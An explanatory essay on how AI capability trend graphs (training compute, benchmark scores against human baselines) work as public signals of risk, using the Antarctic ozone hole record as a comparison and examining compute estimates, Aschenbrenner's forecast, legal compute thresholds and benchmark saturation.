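# Capability trend graphs as public signals of AI risk

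## What the ozone record showed, and how to read a rising curve

A capability trend graph shows how the abilities of artificial intelligence (AI) systems, or the computing power developers use to build them, change over time. Charts of training compute show the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Charts of benchmark scores show results on fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, often with a horizontal line marking the human score. A newer kind shows the "time horizon", an estimate of the longest task a model will complete at a stated success rate, with task length measured by how long a skilled person would take. Since 2023, people who warn about AI have cited these graphs as signs of danger, while companies that sell AI have cited much the same graphs as signs of progress.

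Both sides can use the same line because it leaves a lot out. Capability is what a system can do under test conditions, whether the use is good or bad. A hazard is something that can cause harm, whether or not it has, and harm is damage that has already happened to people, property or institutions. A curve of test scores shows only capability, so anyone who reads it as a warning has to establish the connection to harm some other way.

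The Antarctic ozone hole is a familiar case of a scientific record becoming a public picture of danger. British scientists published the measurements in May 1985, and in September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which phases out the chemicals responsible. This makes it a natural comparison for AI capability charts, though the popular version of the story is wrong in several places.

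### The measurement and the map

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light from the Sun. Scientists measure it in Dobson units (DU). One unit is the amount of ozone that would form a layer 0.01 mm thick at standard temperature and pressure. According to the British Antarctic Survey, the average column of air holds 300 DU, enough to form a layer about 3 mm thick.

Observers at Halley Bay, a British research station in Antarctica, had routinely measured the ozone column for decades. *Common Questions About Ozone* (1994), from NOAA, the US agency for oceans and atmosphere, dates the first obvious decreases there to the early 1980s, in a record going back to 1957. According to NERC, the British research council that archives the series, each monthly value is a simple average of daily averages, and readings are less accurate at either end of the season, when the Sun is low.

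Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin (1985) reported in *Nature*, in *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction*, that spring ozone values had fallen considerably. Air circulation in the lower stratosphere had apparently not changed, so they looked to chemistry and suggested that extreme cold made the Antarctic stratosphere unusually sensitive to chlorine. The October average first dropped below 200 Dobson units in 1983, according to the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt on the blog RealClimate. By 1984 the ozone layer over Halley was only about two-thirds as thick as in earlier decades, according to *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole* by UKRI, the British public research funder. Benedick (2005), who had led the American side in the treaty talks, put the loss at about 40% against the 1960s in his US Senate testimony, *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*.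 The two estimates probably differ because they use different baseline years.

The paper's graph already involved some persuasion. It plotted the ozone values alongside the rising concentration of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chlorine-containing chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans, with the CFC scale upside down so that both curves fell together.

Few people outside the field saw that graph. The image that reached the public was a map made from NASA satellite data. *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018), written by two NASA scientists who worked on the data, tells its history. Bhartia and his colleagues showed the first map, of readings from 1 October 1983, at a conference in Prague in August 1985. It revealed that the loss Halley had measured from one point on the ground covered an area the size of a continent. Later that month Sherwood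 Rowland, one of the two chemists who had proposed in 1974 that CFCs could destroy ozone, borrowed the image at a meeting in Salzburg and passed it to the *New York Times*, which printed it on 7 November. Journals and magazines around the world then ran similar pictures.

Bhartia and McPeters say NASA's software flagged ozone values far outside its expected range of 200 to 650 DU, and that the team spotted the problem within hours. This contradicts a well-known anecdote, which Benedick repeated to the Senate, that NASA's computers threw the low readings away and nobody noticed until the British paper came out. The check against ground measurements held the team up, because the South Pole station was reporting values about twice as high, which later turned out to be wrong. Bhartia and McPeters have their own reputation at stake, but Schmidt, who posted the conference abstract and the letters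 between the two groups, came to much the same view. They also concede that the values in the first map were inaccurate because the software lacked proper reference data for such thin ozone, but the overall pattern matches later maps of the same day.

The word "hole" also added to the record's effect on the public. Schmidt credits Rowland with coining it and the *New York Times* with its first public use. Farman, in a British Library interview, recalled instead that NASA issued a press release, a reporter asked questions, and someone said that it looked like a hole. NASA's *World of Change* points out that the label is a metaphor, since no place is empty of ozone. By convention the hole is the area where ozone is below 220 DU, a level that NASA says nobody had observed before 1979. (Bhartia and McPeters recall satellite readings of about 200 DU from as far back as 1970, so the cut-off is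 a little arbitrary.) Such a cut-off turns a smooth variation in a gas into an object with an edge, an area and a depth, which NASA's maps colour red and yellow.

NASA's lowest ozone reading of the year, a measure of the hole's depth, fell from 194 DU in 1979 to 173 in 1982, 154 in 1983, 124 in 1985 and 73 on 30 September 1994. These figures are lower than Halley's for the same years partly because they record the thinnest spot anywhere over the continent on its worst day, while Halley's are monthly averages above one station.

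### From less ozone to more disease

Readers could see a map of ozone as a health threat because scientists could link ozone loss to illness in a few steps. A thinner ozone layer lets through more ultraviolet-B (UV-B), the band between 280 and 315 nanometres. UV-B damages the DNA in skin cells and clouds the lens of the eye, so a population that receives more of it develops more skin cancer and cataracts over the years.

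The United Nations Environment Programme's *Environmental Effects of Ozone Depletion* (1989), which an expert panel wrote to guide the treaty's members, estimated that every 1% decrease in total ozone would cause a 3% rise in non-melanoma skin cancer. At that ratio, a lasting loss of 5% would mean roughly 15% more cases. The report also estimated 0.6% more cataract cases per 1% of ozone lost, which it translated into 100,000 additional blind people worldwide. The panel's summary linked ozone loss directly to disease, without giving a percentage for the change in UV-B. The panel acknowledged that researchers could make quantitative predictions in only a few areas. It gave no figure for the world's food supply, although it thought any overall loss there would matter a great deal.

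Public bodies used the chain to estimate casualties from ozone figures, both before and after the treaty. In January 1987 *RACHEL's Hazardous Waste News #6*, a campaign newsletter from the Environmental Research Foundation, reported a US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) projection of 40 million skin cancers and 800,000 deaths among Americans. In 1991 new NASA data suggested that the ozone layer over the United States had thinned by 4% to 5%, rather than the 1% to 3% found in earlier studies. The head of the EPA estimated that the difference would mean 200,000 more skin cancer deaths over 50 years, according to *Ozone Loss Figures Sharply Raised; 200,000 More Deaths Likely* in the Los Angeles Times. UNEP's *443 million skin cancer cases in the United States* reports a much later EPA estimate that full implementation of the treaty will prevent that many cases, along with 63 million cataracts,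 among Americans born between 1890 and 2100. All of these figures are estimates from models.

The picture showed a thinning ozone layer, and readers inferred the harm from a link that medicine had already established. The inference was less direct than it looked, because hardly anybody lives under the Antarctic hole and the polar regions receive comparatively little UV-B. The projected cancers were among people at middle latitudes, where, according to Benedick, thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically significant ozone loss at the time of the talks. Nor had anyone detected an increase in UV-B at the ground, and the readings that existed showed a decrease.

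### What the picture did for the treaty

The process that led to the Montreal Protocol was under way before the *Nature* paper reported the ozone hole. EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks* notes that governments adopted the Vienna Convention in March 1985, two months before the paper, and that the convention gave the UN's environment programme the power to start negotiating a protocol. Many accounts treat the hole as the cause of the protocol. *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*, from the International Institute for Sustainable Development, says governments were "spurred on" by the discovery to add real controls on CFCs. The dates are consistent with this but don't establish it.

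Benedick's account is the main evidence against the popular story. He told the Senate that during the negotiations most scientists regarded the hole as an anomaly that didn't fit the models of ozone depletion and might have had natural causes. Schmidt writes that two rival explanations, an upwelling of ozone-poor air and the solar cycle, were still credible in late 1985. By Benedick's account, the delegates acted on a theory about the future, supported by models whose predictions changed each time researchers refined them. An aircraft expedition was still collecting data over Antarctica as they settled the final text. An international panel did not report until March 1988, six months after the signing, that CFCs and related chemicals had caused the Antarctic losses and that ozone over the populated north had also thinned. Governments then tightened the treaty, and the list of controlled chemicals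 grew from 8 to over 90.

The case that the image mattered rests on its effect on public opinion. Bhartia and McPeters, who helped to produce the maps, accept that the hole arguably had no direct influence on the signing of the Montreal Protocol, but they have "no doubt" that it greatly helped the public and policymakers to accept the phase-out. The sociologist Sheldon Ungar asks in *Knowledge, ignorance and the popular culture* why the ozone hole gained some public understanding and concern when climate change did not, given that most people know little science. He answers that ozone came with ready metaphors from popular culture, a shield with a hole in it, and with a risk that people could relate to their own lives.

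Benedick's testimony also gives this side some support. Late in the talks, opponents within the US administration argued that people could deal with the problem by wearing cowboy hats and sunglasses. Congress, scientists, the press and the public ridiculed them, and President Reagan eventually reaffirmed American support for strong controls. That backlash seems unlikely unless the public understood, at least roughly, that less ozone meant more dangerous sunlight. Nobody seems to have measured whether people learned this from the map, from a decade of argument about spray cans or from somewhere else.

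The two camps mostly describe different things, one the scientific case put to negotiators and the other the public mood. The claim that the image produced the 1987 treaty looks weak. There is good evidence that the hole led governments to strengthen the treaty once scientists had explained it, and it plausibly influenced opinion before then. Wide recognition also did not mean that people understood the hole correctly. *Is there a hole in the ozone layer of your climate change?* (Meira Cartea, 2016) reports that eight out of ten Spaniards wrongly believe the ozone hole is the key physical cause of climate change.

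### Doubling times and logarithmic axes

People didn't need training in statistics to see the coloured patch over Antarctica on ozone maps. The AI charts are harder to read because many of them plot quantities that grow exponentially.

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. The usual measure of its speed is the doubling time, the time it takes to become twice as large. If the quantity starts at *A* and doubles every *d* months, its value after *t* months is *A* × 2^(*t*/*d*). Growth by an order of magnitude (a factor of ten) takes about 3.3 doublings, so something that grows tenfold in a year doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

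Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year for ten years, and we plot it on two charts, each 100 mm tall. The first has a linear vertical axis, where equal distances represent equal amounts, and the second has a logarithmic one, where equal distances represent equal multiples.

| Year | Value | Height on a linear axis | Height on a logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 mm | 0 mm |
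| 2 | 4 | 0.4 mm | 20 mm |
| 4 | 16 | 1.6 mm | 40 mm |
| 6 | 64 | 6 mm | 60 mm |
| 8 | 256 | 25 mm | 80 mm |
| 10 | 1,024 | 100 mm | 100 mm |

On the linear axis, the line looks almost flat for six years and then shoots up, with half of the whole climb in the final year. The growth rate is the same throughout, although something seems to change around year eight. If the chart ended at year eight, with 256 at the top, the line would have the same shape, and the steep rise would come two years earlier. The steep rise always appears near the right-hand edge, wherever the chart ends.

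On the logarithmic axis the series is a straight line that climbs 10 mm a year. This axis is better for judging whether growth is steady, because any change in the rate shows up as a bend. It also makes large differences look small. A 20% mistake in the last value shifts the point by 20 mm on the linear chart but by less than 3 mm on the logarithmic one. A straight line also tempts people to extend it. If the true doubling time were fifteen months rather than twelve, the value after ten years would be 256 rather than 1,024, so a modest error in the slope would make the forecast four times too high. Neither axis shows where the growth has to end. Psychologists have run experiments on how lay readers cope with such curves, but the chart-maker chooses the axis before any reader sees the chart.

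### What to ask of a chart

Five questions are worth putting to any graph that someone offers as a sign of danger.

An AI chart may plot a test score, a statistical estimate fitted to many scores, or something developers put in, such as computing power.

A reader can ask who made a curve and who paid for it, and the answer can be surprising. In 1985 the British government, still firmly against CFC controls, stopped funding the Antarctic mission that had found the ozone hole, a decision Benedick attributes to politics. The US chemical manufacturers' association took over the funding because its members wanted the uncertainty settled one way or the other.

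A graph of ozone loss in a specialist journal reaches different people from a coloured map of the same loss in a newspaper.

How readers are likely to interpret a chart depends on its axis, its start and end dates, its colours, any threshold drawn across it and the name people give it.

Interpreting a rising curve also requires knowing which steps lie between it and actual damage. Benedick told the Senate that chlorine over Antarctica had climbed for decades from its natural level of 0.6 parts per billion with no evident effect on the ozone layer. When it passed about two parts per billion, the spring ozone collapsed, which no model had predicted. An accurate graph of chlorine from the 1960s would have shown a steady increase, with no damage to set beside it. Scientists worked out the chemistry connecting the two only in the 1970s.

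## Charts of training compute

Training compute measures an input to AI capability, roughly as chlorine levels measure an input to ozone loss. It is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training takes a very large number of them because it repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its answers. Epoch AI, a research organisation whose data most of these charts use, estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

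### Estimating a figure that nobody has published

OpenAI has never published that number. Developers often don't disclose training compute, as Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains, so others have to estimate it from public information. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), the post that made this kind of chart well known among AI researchers, describes two ways to do so.

The first way to estimate training compute is to count the operations. ResNet, an image-recognition model, uses 11.4 billion multiply-and-add pairs to process one picture. Each pair is two operations, and learning from a picture takes about three times as many operations as processing it. The researchers trained ResNet on 1.2 million pictures, going through the full set 128 times. The total is 11.4 billion × 2 × 3 × 1.2 million × 128, or about 10^19 FLOP.

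The second method estimates compute from the hardware and training time. AlexNet, an earlier image model, trained for five to six days on two graphics chips (GPUs), each with a peak speed of 1.58 trillion operations a second. Chips can't sustain their peak speed for long, so OpenAI assumed a third of it and got 5 × 10^17 FLOP. Counting the operations gave almost the same answer, but for one 2017-era system the two methods differed by about 40%. OpenAI aimed to be right within a factor of two or three.

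For closed models the second method is often the only one available, and its inputs may be leaks. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. Nvidia rates the A100 at about 3.1 × 10^14 operations a second. Over 95 days (8.2 million seconds) at a third of full speed, that makes

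25,000 × 3.1 × 10^14 × 8.2 × 10^6 × 1/3 ≈ 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP,

which is Epoch's figure. The match is less reassuring than it looks, because both numbers may rest on the same leak. Assume chips running at half speed and the answer rises to 3.2 × 10^25.

Epoch AI attaches a confidence label to each estimate, and its *Changelog* records that the labels have represented 90% confidence intervals since June 2024. Few of the republished charts carry error bars, and most errors look small on a logarithmic axis. On a 100 mm tall copy of OpenAI's 2018 chart, which covers eight orders of magnitude, a threefold error would move a dot by 6 mm. That is negligible over a decade-long trend but matters a great deal when comparing two models released in the same year.

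### From tenfold to fivefold growth

OpenAI's 2018 analysis found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, an increase of more than 300,000 times. Moore's law, the rule of thumb that transistors on a chip double every two years, would have given a sevenfold increase over the same period. OpenAI thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop soon, and concluded that work to address safety and malicious use should start at once.

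The trend in OpenAI's chart was already breaking down. Within two months, Carey (2018) argued in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that experiments growing this fast would soon become unaffordable. A later forum post, *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, added newer systems to the chart and found that the compute used in the largest runs had doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, whereas the trend implied about ten doublings.

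One problem with OpenAI's chart is that its 300,000-fold rise from AlexNet ends at AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Epoch AI leaves AlphaGo Zero and its sibling AlphaGo Master out of its preferred trend because most of their compute went on simulating games to generate data. Including them makes growth look faster before 2018 and slower afterwards.

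Epoch's own series runs from 2010 to May 2024. Epoch calls a model "frontier" if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. Compute for these models grew 5.3 times a year over the whole period, and 4.2 times a year after a slowdown that Epoch dates to around 2018. Including the two Go programs lowers the recent rate to 3.3. Epoch tentatively suggests that growth slowed because early researchers had been catching up with spare computing power, while runs beyond about 10^22 FLOP required dedicated clusters. It recommends "4-5x/year" as a summary, or a doubling roughly every five to six months.

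Epoch checked the range of four to five times a year by projecting forward from GPT-3, which took 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train in 2020. Growth in that range gives 1 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP by GPT-4's release, and the estimate for GPT-4 falls in the middle. Compute kept growing after OpenAI's 2018 chart, but more slowly than the chart's tenfold annual rate. That rate would have given about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, ten times too high.

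| Model | Release | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Orders of magnitude relative to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 4 × 10^21 | −3.7 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3 × 10^23 | −1.8 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | 0 |
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 5 × 10^25 | +0.4 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | +1.4 |

### Aschenbrenner's count

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on safety at OpenAI until that April, published the book-length essay *Situational Awareness*. Its first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, used Epoch's compute chart to forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant a system that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and wrote that the claim required only "believing in straight lines on a graph".

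Aschenbrenner's argument begins with the premise that models get predictably better with every order of magnitude of "effective compute", which is the raw FLOP count multiplied by gains in efficiency. If a new training method reaches the old performance with a tenth of the compute, he counts that as one extra order of magnitude. He estimated that raw compute and efficiency each grow by about half an order of magnitude a year. Together they add up to one order of magnitude, so effective compute grows about tenfold annually.

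| Orders of magnitude | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw compute | 3.5–4 | 2–3 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1–2 | 1–3 |
| Effective compute | 4.5–6 | 3–6, best guess 5 |

Aschenbrenner then translated effective compute into ability. He likened GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, and reasoned that a second jump of about the same size should lead to models that match or beat experts with PhDs. He also expected gains from what he called "unhobbling", such as letting a model reason step by step, use tools or work on a problem for longer. He thought these gains would turn chatbots into something like remote colleagues, but he couldn't put them on the same scale, and his headline graph of effective compute leaves them out.

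He called the comparison with children "difficult and flawed", and devoted a section to the chance that developers would run out of text to train on, acknowledging that progress might stall. The table gives a wide range of three to six orders of magnitude, or a thousandfold to a millionfold increase. His best guess of five leans towards the high side, because his best guess for algorithms was two and he described two orders of raw compute as very likely but three only as plausible.

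Aschenbrenner's conversion of effective compute into ability is harder to defend than his arithmetic. He draws a line through three models and assigns each a school year based on his own impression. His estimate of algorithmic progress is also shaky. His best data came from image recognition, where researchers had published openly for a decade. For the leading language models, he had to infer efficiency partly from falling prices, which can also fall because a company accepts a thinner margin. Outsiders still learn about algorithmic progress mainly from what the companies choose to release, such as OpenAI's published series on its pretraining progress.

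### Testing the forecast against later models

Raw compute is the easiest part to check. Epoch AI's trend of fivefold growth a year is about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, took roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, according to Epoch. That is 25 times GPT-4's figure, or 1.4 orders of magnitude more, which is two years' growth at Epoch's rate. The two models were released 28 months apart, so the largest known run was a little behind Epoch's trend and a little ahead of Aschenbrenner's, which would have given 1.2 orders of magnitude.

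The estimates are uncertain enough to change that conclusion. Aschenbrenner's table gives a range of 8 × 10^24 to 4 × 10^25 for GPT-4, and Transformer reports claims ranging from about 10^26 to 10^27 for xAI's biggest run. The gap between the two could be anywhere from 0.4 to 2.1 orders of magnitude.

If the gap really is 1.4 orders of magnitude, xAI used about 25 times as much training compute as OpenAI had. That does not mean Grok 4 was 25 times as able, since ability has no unit that would make such a ratio meaningful, or even that it beat its contemporaries. Transformer reports that evaluators did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, both smaller models. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that xAI had "kind of tried to brute force their way to a result". Compute still matters, and Epoch AI attributes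 about two-thirds of the past decade's improvement in language models to scale and calls compute the best available predictor of broad ability. That relationship is much stronger across a decade of models, or among models built with one developer's methods, than between two rival models from the same summer.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concluded that OpenAI had very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. No earlier model in the GPT series had used less compute than its predecessor, and each whole-number generation had used around 100 times more than the last.

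Developers first pre-train a model to predict text, which is the long stage, and then post-train it to make it useful. Until recently most developers spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. Around September 2024 researchers found ways to make post-training effective at larger scale, mostly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. Epoch estimates that these techniques cut the pre-training needed for a given performance to roughly a tenth. In its example, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training can spend $20 million and $2 million instead, with no loss of quality. OpenAI, under pressure from competitors, released the better and cheaper model instead of spending months on a bigger one.

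GPT-5 was an extreme case of a wider pattern. Epoch notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best-performing models used less than three times its compute. At fivefold annual growth, they would have used more than 50 times as much. Some models did use more compute, but they weren't clearly better, so anyone who watched only the top of the compute chart in those years would have missed most of the best models.

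This evidence can be read in Aschenbrenner's favour, since he had predicted that large gains would come from letting models reason for longer, and a few months later they did. But almost any outcome can be made to fit a trend in effective compute. If ability rises while raw compute doesn't, the difference is attributed to algorithmic progress or unhobbling, which few outsiders can measure. Readers also have no independent measurement of effective compute to check the trend against, as readers in 1985 had satellite data to check the Halley ozone figures.

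Aschenbrenner's raw-compute forecast looks a little high. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch, told Transformer that he didn't expect a new 10^27 FLOP pre-training run until 2027, partly because it would tie up at least 200,000 of the roughly 500,000 GPUs he thought OpenAI had at the start of 2025. Such a run would be 1.7 orders of magnitude above GPT-4. To reach the five that Aschenbrenner forecast, algorithmic improvements would have to supply the other 3.3, which is more than the top of his range for them. His claim about AI researchers is still open, and forecasts based on the length of tasks that models complete bear on it more directly.

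### What the curve no longer captures

As of July 2026, Epoch AI still named Grok 4 as the largest known training run, a year after its release. Steady fivefold yearly growth would have put the record at 2.5 × 10^27 by then. Because the record covers only known runs, a flat stretch at the end of the line could mean either that nobody has trained anything bigger or that somebody has and hasn't disclosed it. Poleg's *Frontier training compute*, which republishes Epoch's data through August 2026, warns that estimates for undisclosed models are uncertain and may change. Epoch predicted in 2025 that GPT-6 would use more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released a GPT-6, but nobody outside the company can check the prediction properly without more disclosure.

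A more basic question is whether the chart should count only the final training run, as it normally does. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that only about a tenth of it went on the final runs behind released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data (training material that other models generate) and basic research. Epoch's analysis of GPT-5 put the total for 2025 at around $9 billion, though both totals are uncertain. So OpenAI's spending on development compute probably almost doubled in the year when the charted compute of its flagship model fell.

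Developers also need more and more compute to run models for customers. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity overall, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found demand for model output growing much faster than supply. Epoch has changed its own charts in response, and its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes new estimates of how much compute five leading developers devote to research, training and use. These estimates are a better indicator of how widely AI is operating, and so perhaps of exposure to harm, than the size of any single training run. They are also harder to take in than a chart with one line and well-known names along it.

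### Compute thresholds in law

The FLOP count has had its clearest practical effect as a trigger for legal requirements. It suits lawmakers because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when the model's capabilities can't yet be tested.

The European Union's AI Act (2024) presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Developers of such models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, secure them against theft and report serious incidents. A developer can contest the presumption by arguing that its model does not pose systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold. In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked it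 in January 2025. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, uses the same 10^26 threshold and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also uses 10^26.

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training compute was twice the European threshold and a fifth of the American one, while Grok 4's was well over both. Training compute has grown about fivefold a year, a rate at which it rises tenfold in less than a year and a half, so a threshold that only the largest model exceeds today will soon cover ordinary models. Epoch also projects how many models will exceed various thresholds up to 2030. The projection depends on how much developers invest in the largest training run, how many models they release, and how many of those are close to the largest in compute.

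GPT-5 exposed the risk that a very capable model might fall below a compute threshold that a weaker one crosses. Epoch AI adds that if most development spending goes on exploration, a competitor who learns what worked could copy the result for a fraction of the cost. Lawmakers foresaw some of this. The California law counts compute from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total, and the preamble to the AI Act includes compute used to generate synthetic data. Epoch lists synthetic data generation among the things that make "training compute" hard to define.

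These laws don't show that a chart persuaded any legislator. They use the charts' unit and treat a high amount of training compute as a reason to examine a model more closely, which is a more modest use than forecasting AGI.

### Who saw these charts

The technology press covered the 2018 chart. For example, iTnews' *AI's compute hunger outpaces Moore's law* reported the doubling time and the 300,000-fold increase to IT professionals. OpenAI says it has testified to Congress in favour of more funding for academic research, but doesn't say whether it used the chart there.

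Aschenbrenner's version spread further, mostly among people with a professional interest. Within two months, Kannegieter's *AI Timelines and National Security* (2024) argued to the security-law readers of Lawfare that the essay's assumptions needed more scrutiny. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024) advertised a public conversation between him and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, and its abstract repeated the figures of half an order of magnitude a year. By November 2024, a course at Rose-Hulman, an American engineering college, was teaching the essay, as the slides in *Situational Awareness Chpt 1* (2024) show. Aschenbrenner also set up an investment fund, which gave the forecast an audience that could profit if it proved right.

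Magazines such as The New Atlantis, which covers technology and politics, have the closest thing to a general readership. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* called Aschenbrenner's argument straightforward and gave the gap between GPT-2 and GPT-4 as five orders of magnitude. Aschenbrenner had written 4.5 to 6. Replacing the range with a single number made the estimate easier to remember and harder to doubt.

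No poll seems to have asked ordinary people whether they recognise a compute chart. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that perhaps a few hundred people, most of them in San Francisco and the AI labs, understood what was coming. His essay widened that circle, but the evidence of its spread comes from policy journals, seminars, classrooms and finance. Its compute chart was probably hard for the general public to read, because understanding the vertical axis requires knowing what a FLOP is and why 10^26 is so much more than 10^25.

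## Charts of benchmark scores reaching the human level

Charts of test scores are easier for the public to read than compute charts because they compare machines with people. In the usual design, each curve tracks the best AI score on one test. The curves climb towards a horizontal line labelled "human performance", and most cross it.

The design goes back to a 2021 paper about Dynabench, a platform for tests that researchers keep renewing. The team drew the chart to show how quickly ordinary fixed tests stopped being useful, not to warn about AI. Contextual AI's *Plotting Progress in AI*, a 2023 post by some of the same researchers, called the first version "hopelessly outdated" and added newer language tests. Our World in Data's *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance* (2024) presents that data to a general audience, covering twelve tests with no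 results later than 2023. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI draws its own version for its annual AI Index, and the chart in the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) covers eleven tests from 2012 to 2025.

### Many tests, one human line

People might score 95% on one test and 80% on another, so chart-makers have to rescale the results before a single line can mark the human level on every test. The two best-documented charts rescale them differently.

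Our World in Data scales scores with Contextual AI's formula, (*X* − *H*) / |*S* − *H*| × 100, where *X* is the new AI score, *H* is the human score, and *S* is the best AI score in the paper that introduced the test. Every curve starts at −100 and reaches the human level at 0. Stanford HAI divides the best AI score of the year by the human score, so 100% matches the human baseline and 105% is 5% better.

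The choice affects how impressive a result looks. Here are two invented tests on which people score 90%.

| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| First AI score | 40% | 85% |
| Later AI score | 80% | 89% |
| Later score on the Our World in Data scale | −20 | −20 |
| Later score on the Stanford scale | 89% | 99% |

On the first scale, the two systems seem to have made equal progress, although one gained 40 points and the other gained 4. A perfect score would be +20 on test A and +200 on test B, only because the first AI to take test B scored close to the human level. Stanford's scale avoids this problem, but it gives credit for guessing. A model that guesses at random on a four-option test gets 25%, which would place it more than a quarter of the way to a human score of 90%.

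Rescaled scores also get mistaken for raw ones. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can repair a described fault in a real software project. Beside its human-baseline chart, Stanford HAI reports that performance on this test rose from about 60% in 2024 to "close to 100%" in 2025, but a leaderboard later in the same chapter shows the best model solving 76.8% of the tasks in February 2026. The first two figures are probably percentages of the human baseline. The web summary, Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026), nevertheless describes the change as a rise in performance "from 60% to near 100%", and The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026) repeats this in much the same words. Readers who take these figures as raw scores would think that AI can solve nearly every task in the test.

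### Who the humans are

The single human-level line represents different groups of people on different benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it represents expert validators, who scored 81.2%. On MMMU, which combines college-level questions with diagrams and charts, it represents the best human expert, who scored 88.6%. Stanford HAI separately discusses LongBench v2, a test of reading long documents, on which human experts scored 53.7% with 15 minutes per question. The leading model scored 57.7%, and the time limit may explain part of its lead.

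A human score below 100% can reflect ambiguous questions as well as hard ones. On language tests such as SuperGLUE, people lost some points on questions that gave no context to settle their meaning. A model can beat the human score by learning how the annotators usually resolved the ambiguity.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues note in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) that human baselines are often missing or inconsistently measured. In its appendix, Stanford HAI explains where the AI scores come from and says it assumes company-reported scores are accurate, but it gives no source for the human scores.

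*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a common human baseline, set by a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education who work under the same conditions and with the same tools as the AI. This would make the human-level lines on different charts comparable. It would also lower many of them, so models would have crossed them earlier. On GPQA, for example, a typical adult would presumably do much worse than a specialist.

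### How a test wears out

A test is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) uses MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering subjects from astronomy to international law, to show how this happens.

When MMLU came out in 2020, it was well beyond the models of the day. GPT-2 scored 32.4%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, and GPT-3, the best model available, scored 43.9%. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023. Later gains were small, with GPT-4o at 88.7% in 2024 and GPT-4.1 at 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that hasn't seen the answer key can't score much above 93%. GPT-4.1 missed 9.8% of the questions, and up to two-thirds of those could have been faulty. The same errors hardly mattered when GPT-3 was missing more than half the exam. AI companies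 have since stopped reporting MMLU scores.

In early 2025 Dan Hendrycks, MMLU's lead author, helped produce a much harder replacement called Humanity's Last Exam. According to Stanford HAI, it has 2,700 questions across dozens of academic subjects, and its designers meant it to be hard for AI and favourable to human experts. The best model at release scored 13.4%, and by April 2026 Google's Gemini 3.1 had reached 44.7%. Scores on the new exam had taken a little over a year to reach about the level of MMLU scores in 2020.

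Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose faster. The 2025 test consists of grid puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new case, so knowing a lot of facts doesn't help much. An early version of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 45.1%, and the February 2026 version scored 84.6%. At that point, 46 points still separated the first and fifteenth entries on Stanford HAI's list. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, has since released ARC-AGI-3, on which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% depending on the software around the model.

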